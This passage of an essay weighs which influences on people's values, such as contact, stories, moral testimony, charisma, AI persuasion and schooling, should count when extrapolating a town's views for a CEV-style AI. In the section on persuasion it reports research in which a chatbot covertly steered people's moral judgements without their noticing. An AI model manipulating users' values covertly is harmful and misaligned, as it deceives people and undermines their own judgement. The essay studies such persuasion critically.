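
Kalla and Broockman explain the result partly by self-image. Giving way to an argument means admitting a mistake, while a respectful listener makes it easier to consider another view. Such listening makes the voter more willing to hear reasons to change her mind, though it isn't itself a reason. They also cite research showing that people argue back less against stories. A story may then persuade partly because the listener has stopped checking it, which is one reason some people suspect emotional appeals of being manipulative. Kalla and Broockman say that their theory is neutral about what the stories contain. The theory therefore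 doesn't rule out a canvasser using a true but unusual story about a violent immigrant to make people more hostile.

One way to check a story is to ask what the listener learns from it about the people in it. In 2018 Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley published 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's perspective makes people better at judging what that person thinks or feels. Participants read emotions from faces, tried to tell real smiles from fake ones, looked for lies and predicted their spouses' preferences. Imagining the other person's perspective didn't consistently help, though most people expected it to. Overall, if anything, it made participants slightly less accurate, and it sometimes made them more confident. They relied less on their own point of view, but what they replaced it with was no better. In the final experiment, talking to the other person did increase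 accuracy.

Yet *What reduces prejudice in the real world?*, a meta-analysis of field experiments since 2009, suggests that imagining another's perspective may reduce prejudice more than contact does. So a method can make people fonder of a group without helping them understand it. A model that counted warmer feelings as growth would count a herder's generous but mistaken picture of life at an animal sanctuary as growth too.

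Asking people about their lives is safer than imagining those lives. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) examined several ways of using stories separately, and its evidence supports "perspective-getting", which here means hearing about another person's experiences. The residents should therefore spend their time together asking each other questions, and the builder shouldn't assume that someone with a vivid imagination already knows the answers.

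### When friendship misleads

Reduced prejudice can be a misleading measure of whether contact has succeeded, though most research on contact uses it. In a 2009 study that showed why, Tamar Saguy and colleagues divided students into two groups and gave one the power to distribute course credits. Before that group distributed the credits, members of both groups talked about either what they had in common or how they differed. After talking about what they had in common, the powerless group paid less attention to the inequality and expected a fairer share than after talking about differences, but the powerful group favoured itself just as much.

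John Dixon and colleagues found a related pattern in a survey of South Africans. White people who had more contact with black people were more likely to support policies for racial equality, while black people who had more contact with white people were less likely to support them. A survey can't show that contact caused the difference, and some respondents may have had good reasons for changing their minds. A 2020 study by Tabea Hässler and colleagues of nearly 13,000 people in 69 countries found the same general pattern, except that in both advantaged and disadvantaged groups, people who had more contact were more willing to work together for equality, so friendship need not make people accept unfair treatment.

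In Saguy's experiment, the powerless group predicted a fair share and didn't get one, so the builder could identify the mistake without a theory of justice. In the town, hired hands who dine with a friendly landowner might stop asking for higher wages because they trust him to raise them. A filter should remove their contentment if he doesn't plan to. The case is harder if the hands know he won't raise their wages and no longer mind.

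Acquaintance can also weaken a correct judgement of a wrongdoer. Nehemiah Adams, a Boston minister, spent three months in the American South in 1854 and returned with a book, *A South-Side View of Slavery*, that praised much of what he had seen. Slaveholders were free to show a white visitor hospitality, whereas an enslaved person who spoke frankly to him took a serious risk. Adams did learn some facts on his journey, but his hosts' kindness could not make up for what enslaved people, who had the most to tell him, could not safely say.

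Whoever arranges the visits can therefore strongly influence the outcome. Mousa invited only Muslims whom the Islamic State had displaced, so no Christian would play beside someone who might have collaborated with it. She also kept Muslims to about a quarter of each team so that the Christians would feel comfortable. She acknowledges that this probably favoured a good experience. Her choices were sensible because she wanted to know whether near-ideal contact could rebuild trust after a war. A builder who doesn't know which side of the town is right doesn't have that reason for choosing the most pleasant farmers or the most persuasive rescuers.

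### Farmers, rescuers or both

Suppose the guest can spend a month with farmers, a month with people who run a sanctuary for rescued farm animals, or a month with each.

| Stay | What she can learn | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | How an ordinary herd lives and what the work is like | Farms that would never accept a guest |
| Rescuers | How badly some animals fare and what it takes to nurse them | Animals that never needed rescuing |
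| Both | How each group's picture differs from the other's | People in neither group, such as slaughterhouse workers |

Either stay alone gives her true information from a misleading sample. The rescuers see the worst cases, and the farmers who welcome guests are probably among the best. She will probably also come to like the people she lives with in either place.

If she stays with both households, she can use each to correct her impression of the other, and her affection for one may partly offset her affection for the other. But she shouldn't aim to end up halfway between their views, for the same reason that a mixed meeting on slavery shouldn't have aimed at a compromise.

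To test how much the guest's liking for the host contributed, the builder could also run the month again with a dull, irritable host who shows the guest the same farm and gives the same answers to her questions. If the guest changes her mind only when the host is charming, the filter should discard the change. The answers have to match because otherwise the test would also discard whatever the guest learned only because a friendly host trusted her.

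Leaving aside the order of the visits, balanced exposure would require at least the following:

1. The visits cover everyone whom the practice affects, not only the two camps. That includes slaughterhouse workers, families who rely on cheap milk and, as far as anyone can manage it, the animals.
2. Guests visit several households of each kind, and a random draw picks them. Lowe and colleagues had Hindus work either with one Muslim for six days or with a different one each day. The single partner led to closer ties, but only the variety changed beliefs about Muslims in general.
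3. Guests see bad days as well as good ones, including the day of slaughter and the rescue that fails.
4. Hosts can speak without fear of punishment, and guests can question them in private.
5. Each side has a similar chance to be liked.

Even with these rules, the builder must decide what to balance. She could give equal time to each opinion, but then a view held by three residents would get as much time as one held by fifty. She could give equal time to each person affected, but on a large plantation that would have sent Adams mostly to the slave quarters. If she counts the cattle too, they will take up most of the visits, but if she leaves them out, she has already sided with the people who think cattle matter less.

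She could run the model with each way of counting and have the AI act only on conclusions that hold in every run. That fits CEV's aim of leaving options open when people's wishes don't converge. But this rule might have kept the AI from acting at all on slavery. If one way of counting had given slaveholders as much time as the people they enslaved, that run might have left too many visitors as impressed as Adams for all the runs to agree.

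## Moral testimony, exemplars and charisma

When a town's much-loved doctor says she has given up meat, some residents decide, on her word alone, that farming animals is wrong. If she had said the well water was unsafe, nobody would have thought it odd to believe her. Philosophers call a moral claim made without reasons "pure moral testimony", and they disagree about whether there is anything wrong with believing it.

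### The puzzle of moral testimony

In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the Princeton philosopher gives two examples. A driver turns left because his wife has the better sense of direction, which is ordinary. Another man sees nothing wrong with eating meat, but believes it is wrong because his wife told him so. He knows as much about factory farming as she does, so he is relying on her moral judgement alone, which seems strange. McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents a puzzle of this kind for moral realists, who think moral questions have objectively correct answers. If some people are better at finding those answers, it should make sense to ask them.

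Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, thinks the husband lacks moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. If farming is wrong, someone who understands why can follow another person's explanation and give her own. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons and identify the reasons when given the conclusion, and she can do both in similar cases that are new to her. If the doctor is right and reliable, her admirers may know that farming is wrong, but they couldn't say whether the same goes for keeping bees.

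Understanding also affects the moral worth of actions. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because honesty is good for business. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives it only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but he doesn't act for the reasons that make the action right, so she thinks his action is right but not morally worthy. She accepts that people with poor judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

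The philosopher Karen Jones describes Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising any but the crudest kind. When the women in his group say that some would-be members are sexist, he can't see why, but Jones thinks he should believe them. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* goes further and argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. She thinks that when relying on it seems odd, something else explains the oddity. In some examples, the person doesn't know that it is wrong to kill the innocent, and this ignorance is disturbing. In others, the person seems to be dodging responsibility. Still others concern disputed questions, such as whether to eat meat, and nobody should expect to find a reliable informant on a disputed question, moral or not. Hills agrees that this explains some of the oddity but doubts that it explains all of it.

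*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* makes the related suggestion that deferring looks suspicious when the other person is no better placed than you. McGrath herself says it would be odd to ask a friend what the weather is like while you are both looking out of the same window. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) agrees with Hills that understanding is better than bare knowledge, but denies that this is a reason to ignore testimony you know to be reliable.

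For a filter, the worth of a resident's actions hardly matters, since the AI will act on her conclusions rather than her character. Her lack of understanding still matters, because an extrapolation has to answer questions that nobody in the town has raised. Someone who has only the doctor's word can't extend it to those questions or notice when the doctor is wrong.

### Finding the expert

McGrath sees nothing wrong in principle with deferring to a moral expert, but finding one is difficult. You can check a weather forecaster's predictions by going outside, without knowing any meteorology. But if a utilitarian and a Kantian disagree about what you owe to strangers, you can only check them against your own moral judgement, so people with bad judgement will choose bad experts.

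The philosopher Peter Singer proposed that moral experts are people who reason well, understand moral concepts, know the main theories and the relevant facts, and have time to think. McGrath replies that an attentive undergraduate would qualify, and that professors who easily meet these standards still disagree. She prefers to judge expertise by track record. If you have often come round to a friend's view after further reflection, experience or discussion, you have some reason to trust her on the next question.

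But the record counts for much less if the friend's influence produced it. A resident who came to share the doctor's opinion nine times because he adores her has learned very little about her judgement. The builder could count only the times he reached her opinion by another route, ideally before he knew what it was.

### Admiration as a guide

Linda Zagzebski starts from admiration instead of expertise. In *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017), she compares "good person" with "water". People could talk about water before they knew its chemistry, by pointing at some and meaning "stuff like that". She argues that people can likewise point to exemplars, the people they admire most, and mean "a person like that" before they have any theory of goodness. They can then study the exemplars to find out what makes them good. She defines a virtue as a trait that we admire in an exemplar on reflection.

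Reflection is meant to catch mistakes. You learn more about the person, compare your reaction with other people's, and see whether the admiration lasts. This approach would suit a builder who doesn't want to write down a list of virtues, because she could start from the admiration the residents already feel.

An obvious objection is that people also admire the merely impressive. Zagzebski distinguishes admiration for inborn talent, such as perfect pitch, from admiration for acquired excellence. This distinction excludes a singer with a naturally lovely voice, but it is less useful for excluding a conqueror, whose courage and self-command took effort to acquire and would be virtues in somebody else.

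One of Zagzebski's examples shows how far reflection depends on information. She chose Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities for people with intellectual disabilities, as a modern saint. In 2020, the year after he died, an inquiry for L'Arche found that he had manipulative sexual relationships with at least six women, and a report in 2023 raised the number to at least 25. Many thoughtful people had admired him for decades. Zagzebski can fairly say that they stopped once they learned the facts, and the modelled people would have known those facts if they "knew more". But more facts need not settle which exemplars to follow. The herders might admire a patient old herdswoman and their critics a tireless rescuer, even if both groups knew everything about both people.

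### Charisma

The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for a quality that makes people treat someone as having superhuman or at least exceptional powers. He contrasted charismatic authority with authority that rests on tradition or on legal rules. Charisma in his sense depends on how followers regard their leader, whether or not they are right. They expect proof of the leader's powers, and may abandon a prophet whose miracles stop.

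In 2016, John Antonakis and colleagues defined charisma as signalling by a leader that is symbolic, emotional and based on values. They kept the leader's success out of the definition so that researchers could test whether charisma causes it. The signals include metaphors, stories, rhetorical questions, expressions of moral conviction and an animated voice. In a field experiment that Antonakis published with other colleagues in 2022, temporary workers prepared envelopes for a fundraising campaign. Those who first heard a speech with these features produced about 17% more than those who heard a standard speech. This is an effect on effort, which can increase without any change in a person's values.

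False beliefs about a speaker can change how people respond. In 2011 Uffe Schjoedt and colleagues scanned the brains of about twenty Christians who believed in healing prayer and about twenty non-religious people while they listened to recorded prayers. The researchers told them that some of the speakers were non-Christians, some were ordinary Christians and some were Christians with healing powers, but ordinary Christians had read all the prayers. When the believers thought they were hearing a healer, activity fell in parts of the prefrontal cortex that help people plan and monitor their actions. Believers whose activity fell more later rated the speakers as more charismatic and reported feeling God's presence more strongly.

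The researchers suggested that believers hand over some of their monitoring to a speaker they trust. That may be right, but the sample was small, and we can't tell from a drop in activity what someone has stopped doing. The believers might have relaxed. The experiment also didn't test whether they became more willing to accept a new moral view.

### Evidence, demonstration and deference

The doctor could change the residents' values in three ways, and only one of them depends on her standing alone.

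If she has spent thirty years treating slaughterhouse workers and has usually judged people fairly, her opinion of the slaughterhouse is some evidence even if she gives no reasons. Testimony like hers may also justify attitudes. Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, argues that a very reliable informant's testimony can justify you in approving of something, as well as in believing that it is good.

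Her life can also be a demonstration. A resident who thought that nobody could live well without meat sees that, at seventy, she cycles to her patients every morning in excellent spirits. He learns that such a life is possible, though not that everyone ought to live it. McGrath thinks something similar happened in the 1990s, when well-loved public figures came out as gay, people could see for themselves that their lives were good, and opinion about same-sex couples changed quickly.

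The residents can also simply defer to a doctor, even if she gives reasons. Galley distinguishes blunt deference, where the speaker doesn't expect the listener to see why her reasons support the conclusion, from subtle deference, where she does expect this but leaves no room to argue back. A doctor who explains her diet clearly and then adds "think it over and you'll see I'm right" may get subtle deference. By contrast, *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when it is cooperative instead of deferential.

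Prestige can also spread a habit through a whole population by imitation, without anyone deferring on a moral question.

### The removal question

One way to separate the effect of the doctor's charm from the effect of what she says is to ask whether the change would still happen if someone unremarkable said the same things.

Suppose a dull clerk in the town announces that he has given up meat, and nobody's view changes. Then the residents were responding to the doctor herself, and the filter should discard the change unless her opinion was good evidence. If she had instead shown them accurate figures on injuries at the slaughterhouse, and the clerk had changed as many minds by showing the same figures, the filter should keep the change.

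The test is misleading in Peter's case. If a passing stranger with no experience of sexism had told him that the men were sexist, he would have had little reason to believe it, so his change of view fails the test even though he was right to trust the women. A mother who forgives her son's killer raises a similar problem. People who hear her may come to think that forgiveness is possible after such a loss. The same words from someone who has lost nobody would prove very little, because her experience is part of the content.

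So the builder should remove only the speaker's charisma. The replacement should have the same experience and record of good judgement, but be dull, like the irritable host on the farm. A dull woman who had experienced as much sexism could still have convinced Peter, and a dull mother who had also lost her son could still show that forgiveness is possible. This doesn't address whose testimony people believe in the first place, since Peter might have ignored the women altogether.

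The test can also mislead in the other direction. A false claim may be just as persuasive from the clerk as from the doctor, and recent experiments on AI persuasion suggest that this happens often.

### Persuasion without a reputation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about a quarter of an hour without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

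| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | How much further the AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

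The AI wrote about 294 words a message and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across thirteen groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, but the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

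In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers did. Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity appeal, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

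The human persuaders were paid volunteers writing to strangers, so someone their audience already knows and trusts might do better. Their anonymity is useful for the removal question because nobody was responding to a reputation. The changes would therefore pass, whether the claims behind them were true or false.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested moral judgements more directly in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who works badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each, and the chatbot covertly tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four acts, they chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

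The persuasive chatbot succeeded in both lowering high ratings and raising low ones. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the chat and 6.8 at the follow-up. Twenty-six of them also had low ratings to raise, and these rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the acts they hadn't discussed barely changed on average. People found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude that people didn't notice the influence.

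That conclusion is less certain than the change in ratings. People can find a chatbot convincing on a neutral topic such as cats, so equal scores don't show that they failed to notice when one was steering them. Comparison with the neutral chats also can't separate persuasion from the effect of simply thinking about the act for five minutes. Extreme ratings also tend to drift back towards the middle, the direction the chatbot was pushing. High ratings of acts that people hadn't discussed had fallen by the follow-up too. The immediate changes are stronger evidence, because comparable ratings of the undiscussed acts had not yet moved.

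### Why success is weak evidence

A speaker's success in convincing people is evidence for a claim only if the speaker would have convinced fewer of them had it been false. Suppose an ordinary speaker persuades 30 in every 100 listeners when she is right and 10 when she is wrong. If you begin undecided and learn that she has persuaded a randomly chosen neighbour, you should now be 75% confident, because she persuades people three times as often when she is right. Suppose a brilliant speaker persuades 60 in 100 when he is right and 55 when he is wrong. Learning that he has persuaded your neighbour should leave you only about 52% confident, because he persuades almost as many people when he is wrong.

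The experiments suggest that skilled persuaders can be like him. Teng and colleagues' chatbot made people more severe or more lenient, depending on where they had started. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite experiments in which chatbots talked people into conspiracy theories, and others in which they talked people out of them.

Persuasion also depends on the listener. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) studies an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit anyone who changes their mind. Successful commenters tended to have values closer to the poster's beforehand, and the two also expressed increasingly similar values as they talked. These are only correlations. An argument that starts from what a listener already cares about may well be a better argument for that listener, but how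 closely the speaker's values match the listener's has no bearing on whether a claim is true, such as the claim that calves suffer.

### Extremely persuasive speakers in the model

A joint extrapolation could contain speakers far more persuasive than any of these, particularly if everyone in it thinks faster and knows more. The builder could slow them down, since an AI held to human length and speed was no more persuasive than a coached debater. But that would also keep true information from the residents, and human speakers also mislead people.

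Checking every claim would help more, but it wouldn't catch the selective use of true claims. The Hong Kong chatbot was instructed to stress harm and irreversible consequences when arguing for a harsher judgement, and motive and pressure when arguing for a milder one. All of these are legitimate considerations, but the listener mainly heard about the ones that supported the chatbot's position.

The builder could therefore give each side an equally able advocate and let the residents hear both, with time to think between messages. She should also wait before recording their views, or she might mistake a change that would mostly fade within a year for a settled one. Waiting doesn't show which views are true, because people forget good arguments and hold some false beliefs for life. Equally able advocates don't guarantee a fair result either, if one conclusion flatters the audience more.

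A reversal question can supplement the removal question: could the same speaker, with the same skill, have led the residents to the opposite view? If so, their conviction isn't much evidence, and the AI should look at the arguments themselves or leave the matter open. But a sufficiently skilled speaker might talk the residents out of anything, including the belief that torturing a calf for fun is wrong. The test would then be useful only if the builder limited the speaker's skill, and she has no obvious way to choose the limit.

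## Education and indoctrination

When teachers tell the town's five-year-olds that farming animals is cruel, the children believe it because their teachers said so. They would have believed just as readily that it is honest care. If a builder filters out both lessons because neither gives the children a reason they can assess, the same standard would also exclude nearly everything small children learn about how to behave, including that they should listen to reasons.

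### Habit before reason

Moral education aims to produce people who can judge for themselves, but it has to start before they can. The British philosopher of education R. S. Peters called this the paradox of moral education, and wrote that children "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke’s Second Perfection*, treats the paradox as a puzzle rather than a logical contradiction. People do learn to think for themselves after such a start, and the difficulty is to explain how.

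Harðarson finds an explanation in John Locke, who distinguished the freedom to do what you want from a "second perfection", in which your own deliberation settles what you want. Locke's drunkard has only the first. He knows that drink is ruining his health and his estate, but at the usual hour his thirst and the thought of his companions drive him to the tavern. To do better, he would have to hold back the desire long enough to examine it, and then be moved by his conclusion. Harðarson argues that on Locke's view this takes habits acquired through practice from childhood, and that a boy who never gives way to other people's reason will hardly give way to his own when he is older.

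Some of Locke's advice sounds like manipulation. He wanted parents to instil a love of praise "by all Arts imaginable" and to make children as sensitive as possible to shame, and several commentators think he cared more about controlling children than freeing them. Harðarson replies that Locke gives shame a limited role, which is to get children used to stopping to think before they learn the true principles of morality. Locke also warned that slavish discipline makes a slavish temper, and wanted adults to reason with children almost as soon as they could talk.

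In *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, Vigani thinks the paradox comes from misreading Aristotle, because forming habits need not conflict with learning to reflect. Habits may even help people see a situation correctly. For example, a girl who feeds calves every morning may notice that one is unwell before she can say how she knows.

If any of this is right, a filter that bans all nonrational influence cannot work. It would leave the modelled infants without the trust, attention and concern for others that they need before they can respond to arguments, and if it were applied only to adults, it would leave the effects of their upbringing in place. So the builder has to tell good nonrational influences from bad ones. Philosophers of education have tried to do this by defining indoctrination, and have proposed four criteria: what the teacher teaches, how she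 teaches it, what she intends, and what state she leaves the pupil in.

### Content, method and intention

Antony Flew tied indoctrination to the teaching of doctrines, meaning beliefs that are false or that nobody knows to be true. But a teacher can teach a doctrine without indoctrinating anyone if she argues that animals have rights, sets out the best replies, and gives top marks to the pupil who argues best against her. Another teacher indoctrinates his class with a truth if he makes them chant that the Earth goes round the Sun and punishes anyone who asks how we know. Flew's criterion also doesn't help with the farming lessons, since the town disagrees about which of them is true.

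The method criterion looks more promising. In *Pressing Your Buttons*, Law draws on Kathleen Taylor, an Oxford scientist who found the same five techniques in prison camps, cults and other settings: isolation, control over what people hear, uncertainty about rival beliefs, repetition and emotional manipulation. Law mainly objects that these techniques instil false beliefs as easily as true ones. Reasoning favours true beliefs, so a teacher who reasons with his pupils risks having them show him he is wrong.

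A reader of Law's essay objected that this is circular, since we use reasoning to find out which beliefs are true. The circularity matters little when the question is whether a calf has a fever, because anyone can take its temperature. It matters more for moral questions, because we have no similar way to measure the answer.

Law accepts that all parents influence their children in nonrational ways, if only by introducing them to certain friends, and he reserves the word "brainwashing" for heavy, systematic use of such influence. A nursery teacher who says "we don't hit" forty times a week and praises the gentle children is using repetition and emotion, but she isn't indoctrinating them. A teacher who uses only arguments might be indoctrinating his pupils if he always presents the other side's weakest arguments, until they assume that only fools disagree.

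I. A. Snook preferred to define indoctrination by intention, so that a teacher indoctrinates if he intends his pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. But a zealot could have this intention and be so dull that nobody listens, in which case he has only tried to indoctrinate his pupils. Law points out that well-meaning people can also brainwash others while believing they are freeing them from error. One of his colleagues went to a strict Catholic school in the 1960s. When she asked in class why contraception was wrong, she had to go to the headmaster, who asked why she was obsessed with sex. She had known she shouldn't ask, although nobody had told her so. Her teachers may have thought they were protecting her.

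The learner's consent doesn't distinguish education from indoctrination either. Law notes that people sometimes sign up for a cult's training camp knowing which techniques will be used on them. People can also learn the truth against their will, like the woman dragged to the slaughterhouse.

### Closed minds

The fourth criterion is the outcome. Harvey Siegel argues that indoctrinated people hold their beliefs without regard to evidence. He allows adults to instil beliefs in children who are too young to weigh reasons, as long as the adults later help the children assess those beliefs. The nursery teacher's rule is therefore acceptable if she or her successors welcome the question "why not?" Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena describe the damage as closed-mindedness. A closed-minded person is so attached to the truth of a belief that she can't or won't give due weight to reasons against it.

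This criterion suits a filter better than the other three because it concerns the pupil's mind rather than the teacher's conduct. It also allows for Peters's paradox, since a person can acquire a belief as a habit and later become able to question it.

A farmer who had excellent, open-minded teachers might refuse to consider any argument against farming because he has given his life to it. His mind is closed, but nobody indoctrinated him. This hardly matters for a filter, since his view no longer responds to reasons, whoever is to blame. Law's colleague is a harder case. She eventually gave up her religion, so her school didn't close her mind for good. But almost half a century later, she still felt guilty whenever she questioned a Catholic belief. A test of her beliefs alone would miss that guilt.

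In *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), Michael Hand argues that teachers may teach a moral standard as true if its justification is robust. In his view, such standards include bans on killing, stealing, lying and cheating, and duties to keep promises and help people in need. He argues that people with limited sympathy for one another and limited resources would keep falling into conflict without these standards, so everyone has a reason to accept them. He thinks teachers may train small children to follow them and explain the justification later. On questions where reasonable people disagree, he thinks teachers should present the arguments without steering students toward a conclusion.

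Farming is probably an open question, because Hand's argument is about what people need from one another, and cattle are not parties to that arrangement. If so, he would object to both of the town's lessons. This gives the builder a fairly definite rule, to instil honesty and leave the question of farming open.

But treating a question as open can also be a mistake. A Virginia schoolmaster in 1850 who told his class that reasonable people differed over slavery would have been wrong, even though many educated people around him did differ. Hand can answer that the quality of the arguments matters, not how many people accept them. The builder would then have to judge the arguments herself, which is easier for a ban on stealing than for a ban on slaughter.

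### The open future

Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. A child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate her right to choose one later by closing off options before she grows up. One of his examples was a 1972 case in which the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Feinberg worried that an education fit for only one way of life would permanently close off the others. In the town, a school that taught only cattle handling would do this. So might a school that made children so disgusted by meat that they could never eat with a herding family.

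One reply is that openness is itself a value the school would be teaching. Suppose a herding family thinks a good life means belonging wholeheartedly to one's people. They can't easily pass this view on if the school presents herding as one of twenty careers. Claudia Mills has also argued that parents can't keep every future open, since the time they spend preparing a child for one life can't be used to prepare the child for another.

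Feinberg's defenders could point out that the herders' upbringing is harder to leave than the open school's. A woman from the open school can join the herders at twenty-five, whereas a herder who can barely read will struggle to become a vet. This is a good reason to prefer the open school, but it doesn't make the school neutral. The woman who joins at twenty-five will never know what it is like to belong without having chosen to. A builder who favours openness should therefore admit that she is favouring a value. She can add that CEV already favours openness to some extent, because it asks what people would want if they thought better.

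### What schooling does to convictions

Schools can change what people believe for decades. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. Voigtländer and Voth counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions about Jews. Among people born outside the 1930s, 3.6% met this standard. People born in the 1930s, who grew up under the Nazis, were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it, after adjusting for education and other characteristics.

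The difference was larger in places that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914. The local number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members had no detectable effect on it, so Voigtländer and Voth think that schools and youth organisations were probably the main cause. They had to infer this because Nazi schooling was universal and left no unschooled group to compare. People born in the 1930s also lived through the war and the defeat as children, and comparing birth years can't fully separate the effects of those experiences from the effects of schooling.

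China's reform of its high-school politics textbooks allows a cleaner comparison. Provinces introduced the new books in different years between 2004 and 2010, so pupils who started school a year apart could study different material. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The differences were about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Views on national identity and the environment did not change detectably in the intended direction. The students also made fewer risky investments, but their political activity was much the same.

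For each question, Cantoni and colleagues estimated a persuasion rate, the share of people who adopted a view among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median was 8%, and more than a quarter of the rates were above 20%. Suppose the town's school taught that farming is wrong, and that 40 of the 100 residents would have thought so anyway. At a rate of 8%, the school would persuade about five of the other 60, bringing the total to about 45, still a minority. At 20%, it would persuade twelve, bringing the total to 52, a majority. Students at an elite university may not be typical, so these figures only illustrate how much the choice of textbook could matter.

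The students reported that teaching methods had hardly changed. New content could therefore shift their views without any new technique, which is another reason not to rely on the method criterion. Some of the content was factual. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one, and students who had used the new one were more likely to know about elections for village heads. If these facts led some students to think China was more democratic, a filter should keep the facts but also add whatever the book left out.

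Between 1972 and 2004, eight of the eleven West German states ended compulsory religious education and let pupils take a non-denominational ethics course instead. Before the reform, high-school graduates had received about 1,000 hours of religious education, more than four times their hours of physics. In *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?*, Arold, Woessmann and Zierow (2024) used three surveys with up to 58,000 adults to compare people who went to school before and after each state's reform with people of the same ages elsewhere. Adults affected by the reform were on average 0.07 standard deviations less religious. They also prayed less, went to church less and were less likely to be church members.

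Arold and colleagues could not tell which pupils had chosen ethics, so the effect on those pupils may have been larger. They found no effect on trust, volunteering, voting or satisfaction with democracy. But the pupils who gave up religious education took another course about values, so this doesn't show that lessons about values have no influence on these outcomes.

All three studies show changes in belief, but none measured whether people would listen to the other side. The German survey comes closest to evidence of closed minds, because the people born in the 1930s had spent most of their lives in a country that rejected what the Nazis taught them. The Chinese students might have changed their views readily if someone had given them a different book.

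### Prisoners in China

"Brainwashing" entered English around 1950 as a name for what the Chinese Communists called thought reform. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) examined how well thought reform worked on Americans. Schein had already interviewed soldiers whom China released after the Korean War. He concluded that their captors had obtained a lot of collaboration by breaking up the prisoners' social groups, but that most collaborators had not changed their ideology. Only 21 American prisoners of war refused to go home, and some of them may have feared punishment there.

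American civilians whom China imprisoned between 1950 and 1956 were a more alarming case. Almost all of them reportedly made damaging confessions, but only a small percentage seemed to be converted to Communism when they came home. One claimed to be grateful for such a light sentence. Some of these changes in conviction may have worn off, since former prisoners later described their treatment as brutal. Schein and colleagues interviewed only fifteen people, chosen because they had experienced the full force of the programme, so we can't tell from the interviews how often it succeeded.

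Agassi (1990), in *Brainwashing*, argues that torture can make people cooperate but never convinces them, because it makes them hostile. In his view, threats, insults and lack of sleep only weaken prisoners' resistance, and the persuasion works by reasoning from beliefs that captive and captor share. He retells a case from the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard's work on the Azande people of central Africa. Two men went to look for honey, and a lion killed one of them. The other was accused of turning himself into a lion to kill him. He denied it at first but eventually confessed, apparently sincerely. He believed in magic as firmly as his accusers did, and they could explain the death when he could not.

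Agassi also claims that anyone who learns how brainwashing works becomes immune to it. If he is right, "knew more" would deal with much of the problem, because the modelled people would know how others had shaped them. But he gives no test of this, and Law's colleague is some evidence against it, since she understood very well what her school had done to her and still felt guilty.

### Growing up as an adult

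Most of the people whose wishes CEV extrapolates have already grown up. The phrase "had grown up farther together" could mean that the builder lets them go on living together from where they are now, or that she raises them again from infancy in better company. Raising them again would be close to what the dean did to Beth, since it would replace their values without giving their current values any part in the change. The word "farther" suggests the first reading.

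Adults can still learn by habit. A resident who spends a year working beside a patient stockman may start to notice fear in an animal long before he can list the signs. Unlike a child, he has settled values to compare the new habit with, and he can leave.

More years of adult life won't necessarily undo childhood indoctrination, though. The Germans born in the 1930s had lived among people with other views for five or six decades, and their views still differed. Nobody surveyed them in 1945, so many of them may have changed their minds since then. But a builder can't assume that time and contact with other views will be enough.

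She might instead judge an upbringing by whether the learner could later reject it. This differs from asking whether the learner approves of it, which proves little if the upbringing also taught her to approve. The builder could check three things:

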